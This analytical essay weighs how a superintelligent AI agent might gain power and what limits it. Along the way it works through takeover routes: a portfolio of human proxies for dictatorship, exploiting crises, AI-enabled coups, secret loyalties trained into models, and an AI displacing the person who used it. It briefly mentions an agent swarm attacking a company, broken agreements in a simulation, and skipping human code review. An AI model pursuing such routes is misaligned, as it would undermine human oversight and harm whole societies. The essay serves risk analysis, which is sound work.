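Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which must run at human or physical pace, perhaps because a supplier has to deliver a part or a chemical reaction has to finish.

| Speed-up of the other 90 days | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 days and 8 seconds | Just under 10 times |

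Suppose a project takes 100 days, and ten of them don't depend on how fast the agent thinks. A hundredfold speed-up in thinking cuts the other 90 days to less than one, so going from a hundredfold to a millionfold speed-up saves less than a day. However fast the agent thinks, the project can't go more than ten times faster unless those ten days are shortened too.

The law also applies to extra copies, with p as the share of the work they can divide among themselves. A hundred copies can read a hundred contracts at once, but they can't hold all the rounds of a negotiation at once, because the rounds must happen in order. A faster agent can at least prepare for the next round sooner.

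Once running faster saves little more time, the agent gains more by shortening the slow part of the work. Cutting the ten days to five would raise the maximum speedup from ten times to twenty. A better method can sometimes do this, such as a simulation that replaces a physical test, but the quickest way is often to skip a check. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could remove it by letting Claude approve its own code, at the risk of missing errors that a person would have caught.

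AI research is a useful test of the law because so much of the work is digital. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. In Amdahl's formula, this would mean that 62.5 percent of the process speeds up, so progress could never be more than about 2.7 times faster. The formula is only a rough guide here, since researchers with more time can find ways to use less computing. Anthropic was more pessimistic and estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research takes that to mean a speed-up of around 40 times, which it thinks would much more than double progress.

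Outsiders have trouble settling the disagreement. METR, an evaluation organisation with extensive access to Anthropic, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Whether the copies would obey

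This section has so far treated all the copies as working for the agent. But the agent may not be able to assume that the machines it creates will do so, just as a human employer can't assume this of staff. A more capable successor with slightly different goals might take the agent's resources and use them for something else.

In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) argues that this danger might lead a machine to restrain itself. He starts with Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which seizes the world's resources to do so. Gans reasons that to gain the power to seize them, the machine might have to create a second AI whose goal is to acquire power. The machine would be unable to control this stronger AI, just as its human makers were unable to control the machine. A machine clever enough to see this would leave the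 second AI switched off.

The formal version, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), uses an economic model called the jungle, in which a stronger party can take everything from a weaker one. Gans makes two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The creator loses control of its resources if three conditions hold:

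- The new AI's interests differ from those of its creator.
- It wants more resources than it could get from parties no stronger than its creator.
- It is stronger than its creator.

A specialist in power meets all three. The paperclip machine would therefore end up with paperclips only if it left the specialist switched off. It could still use a specialist in research, because it could withhold resources from an AI that had no power. Machines of this kind would have to trade for what they wanted, and people would be no worse off for their existence. Gans thinks the greater danger would then be a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

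The result depends heavily on the creator being certain to lose. Suppose the machine has enough steel for 100 paperclips, and a specialist in power could obtain enough for 1,000. If the specialist has a probability q of handing over all the steel and otherwise keeps everything, switching it on yields 1,000 × q paperclips on average. A machine that maximizes the average number of paperclips should switch the specialist on whenever q is above 10 percent. Gans accepts that his argument fails if the machine can solve the control problem with perfect confidence, but in this example it fails at any confidence above 10 percent.

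Gans considers two other ways the machine might avoid this problem. First, it could give the specialist the goal of collecting resources for its creator. Gans argues that the specialist could never be sure it had collected enough power to finish the job, so it might keep using up steel that the creator wanted for paperclips. Second, the machine might improve itself without creating a separate AI, and keep its original goals as it changed. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible, and that the danger returns if it is.

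Exact copies avoid this problem more easily. If the original only wants there to be more paperclips, so does every copy, and it doesn't matter which of them controls the steel. Gans's first condition then fails. His model also rules out coalitions, so it can't represent the situation Karnofsky describes, in which a thousand copies are individually weak but strong together. Gans's argument therefore explains much better why a machine might hesitate to build a stronger successor than why it would hesitate to copy itself.

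Copies with the same goal can still conflict if the goal refers to the agent itself. If Gyges could duplicate himself, both men would want to be king of Lydia, and only one could be. Copies of a machine whose goal is to maximise the balance of its own account would conflict in the same way, as Claude Opus 5's broken agreements in the vending simulation suggest.

Even selfish copies may find it easier to cooperate than strangers do. Suppose two copies can each share a discovery or hide it. If both share, each gains 3, and if both hide, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. A selfish stranger would hide the discovery, because hiding gains it more whatever the other does. But two exact copies with the same information will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each, and sharing looks better. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good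 reason to share, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. A machine could avoid the dispute by making copies whose goals are about the group.

Copies soon diverge because they receive different instructions and see different things. Karnofsky mostly assumes that the machines would coordinate and asks what would follow. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which is some evidence that they can coordinate. Fortune (2026) linked the incident to a pause in some of OpenAI's training. But agents that cooperate on one task needn't share a long-term goal.

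The similarity that helps copies cooperate also gives them the same blind spots. If a false invoice fools one copy, it will probably fool the others, so a second copy would be poor at checking the first one's work. An agent could use differently trained systems as checkers, but it would again have to worry about whether their goals matched its own.

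## Getting other people to act

An AI can copy itself, but its copies can't yet arrest anyone, sit on a jury or repair a power line. Because people still do those things, an agent that wants power over a society needs some people to act for it and most of the others not to interfere.

### Why rulers depend on their supporters

The philosopher David Hume thought every ruler was in this position. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he asked why the many submit so easily to the few when the many are always stronger. He answered that rulers have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor could drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he needed guards to do it, whose loyalty he had to win. Hume thought people obey because they believe that a government serves their interests or has a right to rule.

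A ruler who appeals only to his followers' self-interest is easy to replace. In AD 193 the Praetorians, the emperor's bodyguards, murdered Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, a rich senator named Didius Julianus. He offered each guard 25,000 sesterces, several years' pay. When the general Septimius Severus marched on Rome with his legions, the guards abandoned Julianus, who died after 66 days in office.

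Selectorate theory models this dependence. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who might have a say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs, such as a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship or millions of voters in a democracy. A ruler with $10 billion to spend could give 1,000 supporters $10 million each. Split among 20 million voters, the same money comes to $500 each, so roads and schools are usually a better way to keep their support.

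Small coalitions can be surprisingly cheap to keep. Suppose a dictator collects $10 billion a year and needs 1,000 supporters, whom he could replace from a pool of a million people, called the selectorate. A challenger offers those supporters all the revenue for one year, or $10 million each. After that, the challenger will pick a permanent coalition, and each of them has only a one in 1,000 chance of a place in it. If they value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, they do better to stay as long as the dictator pays each of them slightly more than $1 million a year, which leaves him about $9 billion. With a selectorate of only 2,000, each supporter would have an even chance of a place with the challenger, and the dictator would have to pay each about $1.8 million. This example leaves out public spending and fear, but it explains why a dictator might want many people who could replace his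 supporters.

An outside agent might have more money than the dictator. It could offer each supporter $20 million, twice what the challenger can afford. But anyone who accepts gives up $1 million a year and risks execution, and will want to know who will pay them next year. No court enforces a contract to overthrow a government. Supporters would probably trust a general they have known for 20 years to pay them more than they would trust a machine that can't sign contracts.

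Money works much better for getting ordinary tasks done than for changing people's minds. A printer will print leaflets for almost anyone who pays, and a driver will deliver them without asking who wrote them, so both can serve as unwitting proxies. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion, mostly on advertising and staff, on his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, but won only the contest in American Samoa.

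### Backing a portfolio of proxies

An agent could look for people who already want power and help them get it, instead of paying people to want something new. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes this plan, noting that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over states with human abilities and that a superintelligence would have at least those. The agent could back several human proxies, drop the ones who failed and put more effort behind those who made progress. The essay offers this route as a lower bound on what an agent could do, and says faster ones probably exist. It argues that a dictator's powers would be enough for the agent's purposes, because twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the state needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

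The essayist thinks an agent would find plenty of recruits, since some people have already wrecked their lives under the influence of chatbots. Healthier people get attached too. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* cites the users who demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew it, and the hundreds of people who turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of a language model. But complaining online or going to a parade takes very little effort. One reader of the essay also remarked that the people most useful to an agent, young engineers and security experts, seem surprisingly resistant to falling for a chatbot.

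The essayist argues that luck alone doesn't explain the successful dictators, because most of them had an unusually strong desire for power, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. This ambition presumably helped, since it is rare in the population and common among dictators, but a trait can help a great deal and still leave terrible odds. Suppose one person in 100 million becomes a dictator, one in 10,000 has a dictator's ambition, and half of all dictators come from that ambitious group. Ambition then raises a person's chances 5,000 times, to one in 20,000.

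If the agent's help raised each proxy's chance of success to 1 percent and the attempts were independent, 500 proxies would give it a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent. Lenin failed for years until a world war broke the Russian state. If proxies can succeed only in a crisis like that, and the chance of one is 10 percent per decade, then 500 proxies have just under a 10 percent chance of at least one success in a decade, and recruiting more can't raise it above 10 percent. Waiting helps more, since the chance over five decades is about 41 percent. Spreading the proxies across countries would also help, if crises in different places don't all depend on the same events. The essayist expects AI to cause the crisis, for example through mass unemployment.

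A proxy who gains power may stop taking the agent's advice. Franz von Papen persuaded President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 and expected to control him. In mid-1934, Hitler's men shot two of Papen's close associates and put Papen under house arrest. An agent that ran the new ruler's communications and surveillance would be harder to discard than Papen, but the ruler would also have more reason to fear it.

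### Efficient markets, adaptation and other people's wills

The essay grew out of a friend's claim that the market for power is mostly efficient. In an efficient financial market, prices already reflect what traders know, so nobody can expect easy profits. Likewise, if there were an easy route to power, some ambitious person would already have taken it. This is a good reason to doubt any plan that a clever human could have carried out, but a weaker reason to doubt the plans of an agent with a new ability. Renaissance Technologies, for example, made money for decades in markets that most investors couldn't beat. The agent would keep its advantage only if the ability stayed scarce. If every party and pressure group can rent an equally persuasive machine, their efforts may largely cancel out.

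The friend also argued that societies adapt. Software can be secure one minute and compromised the next, but people notice when something strange is happening and push back. The essayist answers that dictators have won anyway. Germany pushed back after Hitler's failed putsch in 1923 by jailing him and banning his party. But it released him after about a year and soon lifted the ban, and by then he had decided to seek power through elections. Adaptation works against an agent only if the defenders keep adapting and learn at least as fast as the agent.

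Another objection is that most large goals meet opposition from other people, which the ability to solve puzzles may not overcome. If a scientist invents cheap fusion power in an oil-exporting dictatorship, the ruler may suppress it because his friends own the oil fields, and knowing more physics would not help the scientist. Similarly, someone who wants to become dictator of a rich democracy could read every book on persuasion and still fail because the voters prefer to keep their freedom.

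The objection is strongest where people understand their interests and those interests conflict with the agent's, and weaker where people are mistaken or want to act together but don't know who else would join them. Finding discontented groups and convincing each that the others will join is a kind of puzzle, and an agent could be very good at solving it.

### Cortés and Pizarro as precedents

The Spanish conquerors Cortés and Pizarro did something like this in the sixteenth century. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. If so, an AI might not need overwhelming superiority either.

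| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Initial force | About 500 men, 13 horses, a few cannons (1519) | 168 men (1532) |
| Opponent | Aztec empire of several million people | Inca empire, which was much larger |
| Early success | Took the emperor hostage in his palace | Ambushed the emperor and took him hostage |
| Local support | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege | Some Inca generals, later a puppet emperor |
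| Disease | Smallpox struck during the war | An epidemic struck before he arrived |
| Outcome | Capital fell in 1521 | Spanish control complete by 1572 |

If the Aztec empire had five million people, they outnumbered the first Spaniards by 10,000 to one. But the final siege of Tenochtitlan, the capital, was much more even. By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, at most 1.2 percent of his army, and the defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. How Cortés came to lead such an army is therefore the remarkable part of his story.

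Cortés's allies had their own reasons to fight. The city-state of Tlaxcala was an enemy of the Aztecs, and other peoples resented paying the Aztecs tribute. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk by Kokotajlo, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A would-be ruler offers people a better Schelling point than his rivals do, meaning a choice that each person makes because they expect others to make it. Each victory brings more allies for the next battle. The Spaniards later ruled through local elites and the existing tribute system, and broke their treaties with their allies. In the terms of selectorate theory, they replaced the ruler but kept much of the coalition, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power.

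Historians and readers have disagreed about how much disease contributed. Kokotajlo pointed out that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, lost control of the city and fled, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, the epidemic came first. Before reading the histories, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* that the epidemic there had mattered mainly because it reduced the number of Inca troops and started a civil war. For a while he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped the caveat after reading three long histories.

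Disease and civil war do seem to have helped Cortés and Pizarro. Cortés got control of the emperor before the epidemic but couldn't hold the city, and he took it only after smallpox had spread. Pizarro invaded an empire that had just been through a civil war. Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, needed neither plague nor civil war to seize ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers. His case is good evidence that disease isn't always necessary. But he wanted ports, which are easier to take than whole empires, and he had better ships and more support from home.

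Many other expeditions failed. Kokotajlo estimated that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. These failures show how easily a small force can disappear, but they don't refute Kokotajlo, because he is right that there were few empires to conquer.

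The precedents apply to AI only if somebody wants its help badly enough. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers becoming the real rulers, which resembles the portfolio of proxies. Modern states would also be more likely than the Aztecs' neighbours to join in punishing a conqueror, and potential allies can read about what happened to the Tlaxcalans. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that the comparison also assumes that efforts to align AI with human goals fail, that several AIs compete, and that some of them expect to grow weaker relative to others.

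### What the persuasion experiments found

An agent recruiting proxies or allies would have to be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with some very persuasive people. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with either a person or an AI, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the results with those from chats unrelated to politics.

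The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written instead.

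| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the second experiment alone. The same comparison within the first experiment showed the AI 6.0 points ahead before coaching. The improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

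Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. So the AI won by supplying more material, and the experiments don't show that its wording was irresistible.

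In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than the unrelated chat did, and the canvassers raised 7 pence more.

These are large effects for such short conversations, but they faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

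An agent might compensate by having many more conversations. A million 14-minute conversations would take 117 full-time canvassers a year, but the 160,000 copies in the earlier calculation could finish them in an hour and a half. The agent would first have to find a million people willing to talk. Participants in these studies were paid about £12 an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that getting people's attention may matter more than being persuasive once they are listening. Repeated conversations might make the effect last or grow, but nobody tested that in these studies.

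The experiments didn't test loyalty either. Participants who gave away their whole bonus lost only £1, whereas a colonel who joins a coup can lose his career or his life, and has to stay committed while friends and superiors try to talk him out of it. The experiments also paired strangers, so they don't show whether an AI could outargue a colleague or priest whom someone has trusted for years. They make it more plausible that an agent could win sympathy and small favours on a large scale, but provide little evidence about whether people would take serious risks for it.

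### When a ruler no longer needs people

Hume assumed that rulers need people to use force on their behalf. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that followed orders would have removed the need for their cooperation.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the many supporters that past coups needed. In the selectorate example, a dictator who replaced all 1,000 supporters with machines would save $1 billion a year and, more importantly, leave a challenger with nobody to bribe.

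For this to work, the machines must be able to do the supporters' jobs. Planning and office work need capable software, but holding a city also needs robots, drones or other weapons that AI can operate. The machines might not have to replace every supporter, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army stayed out. Current systems still need human help even with AI research, and are far from able to run a government alone.

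The machines must also obey the would-be ruler rather than the law or the institution he works for. A head of state might openly order systems that answer only to him. Someone at an AI company might instead train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. The authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and having outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties. Such a refusal would hinder a coup as the Alpha officers' refusal did.

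The group must also have better AI than those who would resist it. If the courts, the opposition and the rest of the army have equally capable systems, those systems could help them detect a plot and organise against it. The paper therefore warns about a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models.

Someone who used AI to seize power might then lose it to the AI. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that such a person has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it during the coup. That would make it easier for an AI with its own goals to take power for itself. The person would be in much the same position as Gans's paperclip machine, which could gain power only by switching on something stronger than itself.

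## Turning knowledge into technology

An agent that can't get enough people to act for it might build what it needs instead. Many scenarios therefore rely on the agent inventing something nobody else has, which it designs in private and then makes. How long that takes depends on how much of the work it can do by thinking rather than by experiment.

Proving a theorem takes only thought, but finding out whether a drug is safe to take for ten years requires a ten-year trial or a very good reason to trust a shorter one. Most inventions fall between the two. Thought replaces an experiment most easily when somebody has already done a similar one. An engineer can design a bridge almost entirely by calculation, for example, but only because earlier engineers tested a great deal of steel to failure and recorded the results.

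### Brains and culture

Bostrom expects thought to achieve a lot because a fairly small change in the brain seems to have given humans their power over other animals. Ernest Davis objects that much larger increases in brain size came earlier and had no such effect. Brain weights seem to strengthen his objection. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams, a chimpanzee's about 400 grams and a person's about 1,350 grams. Chimpanzees never built laboratories, although their brains are about a thousand times heavier than those of mice. Humans did, with brains only a little over three times heavier than those of chimpanzees. Elephants have not built any either, although their brains weigh about five kilograms.

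So power doesn't simply rise with brain size. Bostrom could answer that the last step crossed a threshold, perhaps the ability to use language. But if a single threshold explains human power, we have little reason to expect another one above it.

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, also doubts that making a human-level machine faster and bigger would make it superintelligent, since a machine that runs ten times slower can do the same things by taking ten times as long. He is right about what the slower machine can eventually do, but an agent that invents in one year what its rivals would invent in ten has nine years to use the invention before they have it.

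*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Davis was attacking stronger claims than Bostrom had made. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or make its owner omnipotent. The correction seems fair, but it leaves open how much power a given gain in intelligence brings.

Some members of the reading group behind *Superintelligence 8* thought that culture explained much of humanity's technological progress. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, yet people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft by storing what they learned and passing it on. One participant suggested that abilities specific to storing and communicating information, rather than general intelligence, might explain this. Another pointed out that people had already spread over most of the planet in the Stone Age, which chimpanzees never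 did, so they must have had a large advantage long before writing. But the clothes, fire and tools that let people live in cold places also depended on knowledge that parents taught their children.

If human technology came mostly from accumulated culture, an AI trained on humanity's writing starts with much of that knowledge, and its copies can share what they learn faster than people can. It should do best on problems where somebody has already written down the useful facts. Otherwise, it must discover them by experiment, as people did.

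### How far ahead an agent can predict

Even an agent with excellent records would sometimes have to wait to find out what happens. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson explain in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) why a superintelligence would fall far short of this. Many systems, including the weather, are chaotic, which means that small errors in describing them grow exponentially.

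If errors grow at a rate λ, an initial error is e^(λt) times as large after a time t. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the most that the forecaster can tolerate, so:

forecast horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better instruments help surprisingly little. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately is about ten halvings, so it extends the forecast by about 20 days.

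| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1 million times | 40 |
| 1 billion times | 60 |

Heninger and Johnson report that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when a guess based on past weather in the same place is more accurate. In this example, instruments a thousand times as good would extend that limit to thirty days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in something as small as a thundercloud grow much faster than errors in a large storm system.

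An agent can't keep improving its measurements forever, either. Suppose each bounce in a game of pinball multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom grows to about 2.4 centimetres, nearly the width of the ball. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely any agent, however intelligent, can know the ball's position and speed together.

Chaos still leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but climate records give a good idea of the odds, though in some systems even the odds change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for long. They don't claim to know how far chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain. Cruder influence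 needs much less foresight. In the persuasion experiments, the AI shifted average opinion without knowing in advance what anyone would type.

### Steering what it cannot predict

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that people cope with weather they can't forecast by building roofs and drains, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. An agent could likewise choose plans that work in any weather.

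Another reader argued that chaos can even help an agent, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. NASA used this in the early 1980s, when it sent an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet. Small manoeuvres and passes by the Moon took it much further than its fuel alone could have.

But steering means repeatedly measuring and correcting. If errors double every two days, an agent that corrects them every two days never lets one more than double, but if it loses contact for 20 days, they grow about a thousandfold. The satellite also had no opponents. A third reader pointed out that opponents who respond quickly could undo an agent's small pushes with much less intelligence than the agent needed to plan them.

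Chaos therefore rules out long plans in which the fortieth step depends on exactly how the third turned out. It is much less of an obstacle to inventing a better battery, because engineers design batteries to behave the same way every time.

The battery takes time because testing how long it lasts means charging and emptying it repeatedly. If it has to survive 1,000 charges and each cycle takes six hours, the test takes 250 days. An agent with a big enough laboratory could test 10,000 designs at once, but it would still wait 250 days for the results. It could stop sooner if it found an early sign of wear that reliably predicted failure, but it would need at least one full test, or someone else's records of one, to know that the sign was reliable.

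### Yudkowsky's quiz

Heninger and Johnson's limits come from physics. Many other claims about what a superintelligence couldn't do have much weaker support, and people often make them only because they can't see how it would do the thing in question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent machines for more than two decades, attacked such claims in a 2026 dialogue set at a quiz show.

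Human security researchers have already learned a secret held inside a device just by watching the device from outside. The host asks a sceptic and a more experienced contestant what a superintelligence could do, including whether it could learn a secret this way. The sceptic says it obviously couldn't, because any visible trace would be too faint and too brief. The host then tells them about the research.

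Yudkowsky doesn't argue that a superintelligence could do anything. The experienced contestant denies that it could travel much faster than light, partly because physics seems to forbid this and partly because aliens who could do it would probably have reached Earth by now. Several readers found the second reason weak, since intelligent life might be very rare.

The host says a superintelligence might do something despite a valid mathematical proof that its program never will. The proof assumes that the computer's parts behave as their makers intended, and researchers have found ways to make real parts misbehave.

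The sceptic also guesses that the smallest factory able to copy itself from raw materials would be about ten metres across. Some single-celled algae not much more than a thousandth of a millimetre across can do this, the fastest in about six hours. They are good evidence that something so small can copy itself, but evolution produced them through billions of years of trial and error, so they are poor evidence that anyone could design such a thing by thought alone.

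The quiz makes a good case that "I can't see how" is a weak reason to confidently call something impossible, especially for someone outside the field. But Yudkowsky chose questions whose surprising answers somebody had already found. Suppose people call 1,000 feats impossible and 20 turn out to be possible. A quiz about those 20 would make the sceptics look wrong every time, although they were right about the other 980.

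Nobody knows the real percentage. An agent that can reach its goal by many routes might need only one of the 20, so it is unsafe to rely on a single confident denial as a defence. The agent would still have to find out which feats were possible. The security researchers did that by testing real devices, so their success is evidence for the power of ingenuity combined with experiment. The quiz gives much less support to a scenario in which the agent must invent one particular machine that works the first time.

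### Mathematics, where computers can check the work

Recent AI results give a better idea of how much thinking alone can achieve, and mathematics is the most favourable case for it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the person who maintained the problem list had missed.

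A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it thought worth publishing into 372 families. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Even if all 4,000 attempts took that long, 500 copies of the model could finish them in a day.

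Some of the results would be major achievements if they hold up, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about which tasks computers can solve efficiently. But OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

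OpenAI also published many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have such a check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worries about serious errors in the rest. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would show how often it succeeds.

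Lean lets a machine do something close to running an experiment inside a computer. The machine can propose a proof, find the mistake and try again without waiting for supplies to arrive or cells to grow. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to Mint, the model worked on the problem for 88 hours, then needed only 17 more to write the solution formally and check it.

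People take longer to check such work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. That is a serious fault if the aim is to help mathematicians, but an agent with its own plans would need only a correct result. It would still have to check that the formal statement matched the theorem it meant to prove, because proof-checking software would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

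Some mathematics turns into technology quickly, since a faster algorithm is useful as soon as somebody runs it. Other results take much longer. An engineer can't learn from a theorem about fluids whether a particular wing will crack.

### Laboratory work still takes weeks

In biology, faster thinking mostly changes which experiments people do. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many medicines do. According to company figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35 percent of its designs attached, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins.

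Suppose each design has an independent chance of working, and a researcher wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The researcher must test between 19 and 29 designs at the typical success rate, or between 7 and 13 at Claude's. Testing fewer designs makes a round cheaper but hardly any shorter, because a laboratory can test them all side by side. This testing still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

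Anthropic's best-known laboratory result so far is an enzyme system, which *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September, together with a new biology laboratory. Scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy genetic information from RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

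While reading DNA directly, one agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, which bacteria use as a defence against viruses and which scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software could have missed the pattern because it sorts sequences by features that people choose in advance.

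Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, notes that biologists had already identified the enzyme, and that the claimed novelty was the arrangement around it. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Shares in gene-editing companies fell, although Aaron Engelhart, of the University of Minnesota's genetics department, said the results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing.

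The search was fast partly because biologists had already spent decades collecting microbes from seawater and soil and reading their DNA. It also drew on an experiment that another group had published in 2022, which provided some of the evidence that infected cells make the system's RNA. Finding out what the system is for will take new experiments.

In November, Anthropic published a second result, on vaults. Biologists discovered these hollow protein structures in 1986 and still can't explain them. Animal and plant cells contain thousands of them. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of vault proteins in simpler organisms and helped choose 44 genes to test in bacteria. According to the Russian article *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), 15 of the genes produced protein that the team could purify, and 7 of those formed vault-like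 particles. Earlier researchers had found similar sequences but couldn't tell whether the proteins would assemble.

Claude also shortened some of the laboratory work. The team cut the time needed to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes, and Claude built a model of their structure from microscope images in 34 hours instead of several weeks. By Amdahl's law, savings like these speed up the whole project more than faster thinking does. Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments.

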